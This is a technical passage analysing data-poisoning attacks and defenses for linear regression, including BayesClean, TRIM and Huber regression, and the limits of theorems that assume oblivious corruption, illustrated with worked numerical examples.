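BayesClean performed about as well as the other defenses against non-stealthy attacks with little poison. At poisoning rates above roughly 20 to 30 percent, it beat most of them, even against stealthy attacks. Its gain also stayed more stable as the poisoning rate increased, and sometimes grew.

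Uncertainty about the weights hardly affects which points BayesClean rejects. The term $x^\top\Sigma\,x$ widens the accepted band by about 1 percent on average on the loan data and about 3 percent on the Boston data, so BayesClean is close to a residual filter whose cutoff is half the overall spread of the residuals. The band is widest for points with high leverage, which a defender should trust least. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues nevertheless credit BayesClean's performance to the model's uncertainty, which they consider more robust than its errors when there is a lot of poison.

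If the residuals are Gaussian, only 38 percent of unpoisoned data pass that cutoff, so BayesClean discards more than the 40 percent that TRIM, SEVER and Proda discarded. Some of its advantage at high poisoning rates may come from discarding more points. Letting TRIM discard as many would be an easy way to test this.

The band also centers on the poisoned model. The table continues the estimate above for Gaussian noise and a poisoning rate of 20 percent, and gives the excess MSE in units of the noise variance $\sigma^2$.

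| Height of the poison | Excess MSE, no defense | Poison after filtering | Excess MSE, BayesClean |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2\sigma$ | 0.160 | all removed | 0.126 |
| $\sigma$ | 0.040 | all removed | 0.034 |
| $0.57\sigma$ | 0.013 | all kept | 0.089 |

In the first two rows, BayesClean removes every poisoning point, but most of the damage remains. It keeps only the clean points that lie near the poisoned model, so refitting to them moves the model only slightly back toward the unpoisoned fit.

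The last row shows what an attacker who knew the cutoff might do. Points at a height of $0.57\sigma$ fall just inside the band. The filter keeps all of these points and only about a third of the clean ones, so the poisoned share of the training set rises from 20 to 41 percent and the excess MSE rises almost sevenfold. The total damage is still small, at 9 percent of the noise variance, but it is more than twice the damage that poison at a height of $\sigma$ does to an undefended model.

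Carnerero-Cano and colleagues did not test such an attack. The penalty in their objective draws the poison toward a distance of $\sigma$, where a cutoff of half a standard deviation will usually catch it. BayesClean's results therefore have the same limitation as TRIM's 2018 results, which also came from attacks that were not designed with the defense in mind.

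## What the attacks mean for guarantees that assume oblivious noise

Every defense so far fails at some amount of poison, often well below half of the data. Other theorems give guarantees even when nearly all of the responses are corrupted, but they assume an oblivious adversary, one that fixes its corruptions without seeing the features or the noise. None of the main poisoning attacks on regression satisfies this assumption, not even those that never use the training set.

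### The oblivious model

As before, each response is $y_i = \langle w^*, x_i\rangle + z_i + b_i$, with noise $z_i$ and corruption $b_i$. In the version of Suggala and colleagues, the features are Gaussian and independent of the noise, and at most $\varepsilon N$ of the $N$ corruptions are nonzero. The vector $b$, including which entries are nonzero, must be independent of the features and the noise, so the adversary cannot target points with unusual features. The adversary also cannot alter features or add points.

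d'Orsi, Novikov and Steurer (2020), in *Consistent regression when oblivious outliers overwhelm*, combine $z$ and $b$ into one vector and fix it before drawing the features. They require only that a share $1-\varepsilon$ of its entries be small.

The theorems aim for consistency, which means that the error of the estimated weights tends to zero as the number of points grows.

### A thousand points at −1 and 1

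A small example shows how much the independence condition matters. Suppose 500 points have $x = 1$ and 500 have $x = -1$, the clean responses are exactly $w^*x$, and the model has no intercept. The least-squares slope is then the average of $x_iy_i$, so adding a corruption $b_i$ to $y_i$ moves the slope by $x_ib_i/1000$.

Suppose an adversary shifts 400 of 1,000 responses by 10. If a coin toss decides the direction of each shift, the change in the slope has a standard deviation of $10\sqrt{400}/1000 = 0.2$. If the adversary instead adds 10 where $x = 1$ and subtracts 10 where $x = -1$, all the shifts change the slope in the same direction, for a total of 4. The excess MSE averages 0.04 with random directions and is 16 with directions matched to $x$. With 100,000 points and the same share corrupted, the standard deviation for random directions falls to 0.02, but matched shifts still move the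 slope by 4.

A robust method widens the gap. Least absolute deviations (LAD) minimizes the sum of the absolute residuals, and in this example its slope is the median of $x_iy_i$. Suppose the adversary now shifts 600 of the 1,000 responses:

| Shifts | Values of $x_iy_i$ | LAD slope |
|---|---|---|
| Blind | 400 at $w^*$, about 300 at $w^*+10$, about 300 at $w^*-10$ | $w^*$ |
| Matched | 400 at $w^*$, 600 at $w^*+10$ | $w^*+10$ |

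The blind shifts could move the median only if at least 500 of the 600 coin tosses came out the same way, which is 16 standard deviations from the expected number. Even with 900 blind shifts, LAD recovers the true slope 99.9 percent of the time. With 990, it does so less than a quarter of the time, because ten clean points are too few to offset the imbalance in the coin tosses. Matched shifts determine the LAD estimate as soon as they are in the majority.

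When the clean responses are noisy, matched shifts also do harm at corruption rates below one half. Let the noise be Gaussian with a standard deviation $\sigma$ much smaller than 10, and let the adversary shift 400 responses. With blind shifts, LAD has a typical error of $0.066\sigma$, compared with $0.040\sigma$ without corruption. With matched shifts, its slope is about $0.97\sigma$ too high, and more data do not reduce this error. No other method can guarantee a smaller error, because an adversary who chooses the false values well can make the data for two slopes $1.93\sigma$ apart look exactly alike. Any estimate is then at least $0.97\sigma$ from one of the two slopes.

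### What the theorems prove

Bhatia and colleagues, who had introduced hard thresholding in 2015, proved in 2017 that a version of it is consistent against an oblivious adversary. Their result requires the corrupted share to stay below a small constant, which Suggala and colleagues put at about 1 percent. A fixed threshold can get stuck at a wrong solution when there are many outliers. Suggala and colleagues therefore choose the threshold anew in each round, with some added randomness. Up to logarithmic factors, their error is of order

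$$\frac{\sigma}{1-\varepsilon}\sqrt{\frac{d}{N}} ,$$

and $\varepsilon$ may be as high as $1 - c/\log\log N$ for an unspecified constant $c$. This limit approaches 1 very slowly. With $c = 1$, it is 62 percent for a million points and 70 percent for a trillion. At a slightly worse error rate, the limit rises to $1 - c/\log N$, or 93 percent for a million points.

d'Orsi and colleagues obtain a better result with plain Huber regression. For Gaussian features, the squared error of the weights is of order $d/\bigl((1-\varepsilon)^2N\bigr)$ once $N$ exceeds a multiple of $d/(1-\varepsilon)^2$, and both expressions are optimal up to constants. Oblivious corruption therefore has the same effect as a smaller dataset. If only 10 percent of the responses are clean, the learner needs on the order of a hundred times as many points. The example follows the same rule: with 60 percent of the responses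 clean, blind shifts raised LAD's typical error by a factor of $1/0.6$.

They also give a faster algorithm for Gaussian features. It computes the median of $y_i/x_{ij}$ for each feature $j$, subtracts the resulting predictions, and repeats with fresh data. *Consistent Estimation for PCA and Sparse Regression with Oblivious Outliers* (2021) adds penalties to the Huber loss to exploit structure, such as a weight vector with few nonzero entries.

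For other features, d'Orsi and colleagues require that no small group of points dominate any direction. In the vector of any linear model's predictions on the training points, the largest $C\,d/(1-\varepsilon)^2$ entries may account for at most 90 percent of the Euclidean length, where $C$ is a large constant. The house-price data of Jagielski and colleagues cannot satisfy this. With $d = 275$ features and 20 percent corruption, $d/(1-\varepsilon)^2$ is 430 even before multiplying by $C$, and there are only 467 clean training points. The largest 430 of 467 entries always account for at least 96 percent of the length. The theorem would therefore not cover the house data even if the corruption were oblivious.

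Norman and colleagues drop the Gaussian assumption and require only bounded or sub-Gaussian features and noise. Their algorithm makes small gradient steps on the Huber loss and doesn't need to know $\varepsilon$. Their proof for centered features, which average zero, shows where independence enters. The average Huber loss of the corrupted points under weights $w$ is

$$H(w) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[h_R(\langle w-w^*, x\rangle - z - b)\,\big|\, b\neq 0\bigr].$$

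If we hold $z$ and $b$ fixed and average over $x$, the average loss is at least the loss at the average residual, because the Huber loss is convex. The term $\langle w-w^*, x\rangle$ averages to zero, so $H(w) \ge H(w^*)$. The corrupted points can have enormous residuals, but their average loss is no lower at any wrong weights than at the true ones, so the clean points determine which weights minimize the total loss. This averaging is valid only if $b$ does not depend on $x$. With the matched shifts $b = 10x$, $H$ is minimized at $w^*+10$.

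The method also works on uncentered features if they vary in every direction. But Norman and colleagues prove that every learner can fail when the features are neither centered nor varied in every direction. In their example, $x$ is always 1 and the true weight $w^*$ is either 1 or −1. The adversary adds $-2w^*$ to half of the responses, so half of them are 1 and half are −1 whichever weight is true.

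A feature that always equals 1 is an intercept, so the example matters in practice. If the model with points at $\pm1$ also has an intercept, and the adversary raises 600 randomly chosen responses by 10 each, LAD still finds the slope $w^*$, but its predictions are 10 too high everywhere. A guarantee for the slopes therefore does not guarantee a low MSE, which availability attacks aim to raise.

### Results from 2025 and 2026

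Recent papers examine how far the independence condition can be relaxed and how much data the oblivious model requires. *Information-Computation Tradeoffs for Noiseless Linear Regression with Oblivious Contamination* (2025) considers Gaussian features and clean responses that contain no noise. About $d/(1-\varepsilon)$ points are enough in principle, but the known efficient algorithms need about $d/(1-\varepsilon)^2$. With 275 features and 10 percent of responses clean, these are 2,750 and 27,500 points, ignoring constant factors.

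*Robust Regression with Adaptive Contamination in Response* ranks seven kinds of contamination by strength. In the strongest kind that still permits consistent estimation with a constant share of corruption, the features are clean but the false responses may depend on them. Consistent estimation therefore does not strictly require the corruption to be independent of the features. If the share of corrupted responses may also vary with the features, the error no longer falls below order $\sigma\varepsilon$.

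This is consistent with the example with points at $\pm1$. A large Gaussian sample contains a few points with very large features. At those points, even similar slopes predict clearly different responses, so the clean responses can reveal that a slope is wrong. There are no such points when features are restricted to $\pm1$ or to $[0,1]$. The paper's computational barriers also suggest that fast algorithms could not make use of the large-feature points.

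Corrupted features are worse than corrupted responses. In *Linear Regression under Missing or Corrupted Coordinates*, Diakonikolas, Diakonikolas and colleagues (2025) study an adversary who inspects the data and replaces individual entries. They show that the best achievable error stays above zero no matter how many samples the learner collects.

*Quantile Randomized Kaczmarz for Streaming Linear Systems with Massart Noise* (2026) analyzes an algorithm that processes a stream of linear equations. The algorithm's error bound is sharper when the corrupted values are independent of everything else than when an adversary picks them to do the most damage.

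### Checking the attacks against the assumptions

The poisoning attacks add points, so we have to reinterpret the oblivious model slightly to apply it to them. For an added point, let $b$ be the difference between its response and the response a clean point with the same features would have had. The table compares the attacks with what the oblivious model permits.

| Source of corruption | Uses the training data | Chooses the features | Corruption depends on the features |
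|---|---|---|---|
| OptP, white-box | yes | yes | yes |
| OptP on substitute data | no | yes | yes |
| StatP | only their mean and covariance, plus queries to the model | yes, at corners | yes |
| Flip | no | yes, by selecting real points | yes |
| Stealthy attack of Carnerero-Cano and colleagues | yes | yes | yes |
| Optimized shifts of existing responses | yes | no | yes |
| *Permitted in the oblivious model* | *no* | *no* | *no* |

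OptP violates every condition when the attacker has the training data. If the attacker uses substitute data instead, OptP still violates all but the first, and it did about as much damage in most of the tests by Jagielski and colleagues.

StatP and Flip need much less information. StatP sets the false response opposite the model's prediction and Flip sets it opposite the original response, so in both attacks it depends on the features. Suppose the slope in the $\pm1$ example is positive and below 10, and responses may range from −10 to 10. Both attacks then produce points with $y = -10x$, which amounts to a matched shift. An attacker needs to know the permitted range and the sign of the slope to construct these points, but doesn't need any of the training data.

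An attack made with limited knowledge is therefore not necessarily oblivious. Flip is oblivious only in Blanc and Valiant's broader sense, which gives a defender little assurance.

### False responses and high leverage

Huber regression was almost immune to Flip but did worse than no defense under OptP, probably because the Huber loss limits the influence of large residuals but not of high-leverage points. This is an interpretation, since neither Jagielski and colleagues nor Müller and colleagues report both attacks against the same Huber model.

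In the $\pm1$ example, suppose the attacker adds points at $x = 10$ that all lie on a line with the wrong slope. The LAD slope is a weighted median of $y_i/x_i$ with weights $|x_i|$. The 1,000 clean points have a total weight of 1,000, so 101 poisoning points are enough to outweigh them, at a poisoning rate of $\varepsilon = 0.092$. With $x = \pm1$, the attacker would need 1,001 points. Huber regression with a small threshold behaves nearly the same way.

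Scaling data to $[0,1]$ bounds each feature, but a point can still lie far from the clean points in a direction where they hardly vary. In the earlier example with two nearly duplicate features, the difference between them was about nine times as large at the poisoning point as at a typical clean point.

*Defending Regression Learners Against Poisoning Attacks* (2020) provides a partial test by applying the gradient attack of Jagielski and colleagues to five datasets at poisoning rates of up to 20 percent. The last column gives the average change in MSE when Huber regression replaces undefended ridge regression, first for boundary flipping and then for inverse flipping.

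| Dataset | Features | Training points | Features per point | Change in MSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House prices | 274 | 840 | 0.33 | +100%, +47% |
| Simulated radio transmissions | 111 | 502 | 0.22 | +29%, +7% |
| Loans | 88 | 840 | 0.10 | +22%, +24% |
| Computer hardware | 6 | 125 | 0.05 | −36%, −40% |
| Simulated power grid | 12 | 840 | 0.01 | −7%, −2% |

The paper attributes the failures to the number of features, because poisoning points may not stand out from the noise in high dimensions. The leverage explanation fits the same results, because the average leverage of a training point in a least-squares fit is roughly the number of features divided by the number of training points, and this ratio also separates the failures from the successes.

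Other results suggest that the number of features is not the whole explanation. In the experiments of Carnerero-Cano and colleagues, Huber regression did poorly on the Boston housing data, with 13 features and 253 training points, but not on the appliance data, with 16 features and 9,868 points. It also withstood Flip on the warfarin data, which have well over a hundred features after preprocessing. The ratio of features to training points cannot fully explain the results either, because it is nearly the same for the Boston and hardware datasets, which gave opposite results. That difference may be due to the different attacks and poisoning rates used in the two papers. A direct test would run OptP against the same Huber model three times, changing only the responses, only the features, or both.

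The 2020 paper also weakens the evidence for TRIM. In the published code for the 2018 experiments, the poisoning points came after the clean ones, and TRIM took the first $n$ rows as its starting subset, so it started from exactly the clean data instead of a random subset. With the rows shuffled, TRIM's error was 38 to 70 percent lower than an undefended model's on the house data and 1 to 2 percent lower on the loan data, but 7 to 32 percent higher on the radio data. The 2018 finding that TRIM stays within 1 percent of the clean model therefore depended on a starting point that a real defender would not have.

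### When corruption is plausibly oblivious

The oblivious model suits faults whose timing and size don't depend on the features, such as a sensor that occasionally adds a random offset to its readings. It also suits noise with very heavy tails. Suggala and colleagues treat the extreme values of such noise as corruptions and obtain nearly the same error rate for Cauchy noise, which has no mean, as for well-behaved noise.

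Many ordinary errors fit the oblivious noise model less well than they seem to. A sensor that fails in hot weather violates the independence assumption if temperature is one of the features. A misplaced decimal point that multiplies the response by ten adds a corruption equal to nine times the response, which itself depends on the features.

Errors that replace a response instead of shifting it also violate the model. Suppose a broken sensor reports 0 for 600 of the 1,000 points at $\pm1$, half of them on each side. This is equivalent to a matched shift of $-w^*x$, and the LAD slope becomes 0. If the sensor reports 999 instead, 300 values of $x_iy_i$ are 999 and 300 are −999, so the median of all 1,000 values, which is the LAD slope, stays at $w^*$ if $|w^*| < 999$. An implausible error code can therefore do less harm to a robust fit than a plausible value.

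Suggala and colleagues list click fraud and fake ratings among the applications of the oblivious model. Fraudsters usually choose which advertisements to click and which products to rate, so the model's independence assumption is doubtful in these cases.

A randomized experiment can come close to enforcing independence. If the experimenter assigns treatments at random, and whoever controls the measuring devices doesn't know the assignment, that person cannot match false readings to treatments. This protection fails if the true readings reveal who received which treatment.

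For data that already exist, a practitioner can check several things:

- **Who supplied the features.** If someone who might falsify responses also supplied the features, the oblivious model does not apply, and no statistical test is necessary.
- **Whether large residuals depend on the features.** In the $\pm1$ example with 400 matched shifts, all 400 large residuals from a LAD fit have the same sign as $x$. With blind shifts, about 200 would, give or take 10. With 600 matched shifts, the fit follows the false points, and the 400 clean points have large residuals with the opposite sign to $x$. The test then still reveals the dependence but not which group is clean.
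- **How much each source matters.** Refitting the model without one contributor at a time shows whether any of them has an unusually strong influence on the weights.

Passing these checks does not prove independence, because masking can hide poisoning points with high leverage from a test of large residuals.

### The case for these theorems and their limits for security

Oblivious corruption increases the number of points a learner needs, but corruption matched to the features can leave an error that no amount of data removes. Methods designed for stronger adversaries cannot always replace those designed for oblivious noise. In simulations by Suggala and colleagues, the methods for stronger adversaries failed to recover the weights when an oblivious adversary had corrupted nearly all the responses. Unlike TRIM, some methods for oblivious noise also work without an estimate of the share of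 data that is corrupted. The impossibility results for oblivious noise apply to poisoning too, because an adversary who can see the data can choose to ignore it.

In a security setting, the attacker decides whether the assumption holds. There is no reason to expect a faulty sensor's errors to match the features, but an attacker has a strong incentive to match them. In the least-squares example, matched shifts did 400 times as much damage as blind ones. A tolerance of 90 percent blind corruption therefore does not mean that a system can withstand even 10 percent poison. The earlier limits for adaptive adversaries apply instead, but they cover only corrupted responses, and a poisoner usually controls the features as well.

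A system may face random faults and a dishonest contributor at the same time. Suppose the 1,000 noisy points at $\pm1$ include 300 blind shifts from faulty sensors and 20 matched shifts from one contributor. The 20 matched shifts move the LAD slope by about $0.04\sigma$, less than its typical sampling error of $0.06\sigma$. If that contributor could submit points at $x = 50$ instead, those 20 points would outweigh the other 980 and determine the slope.
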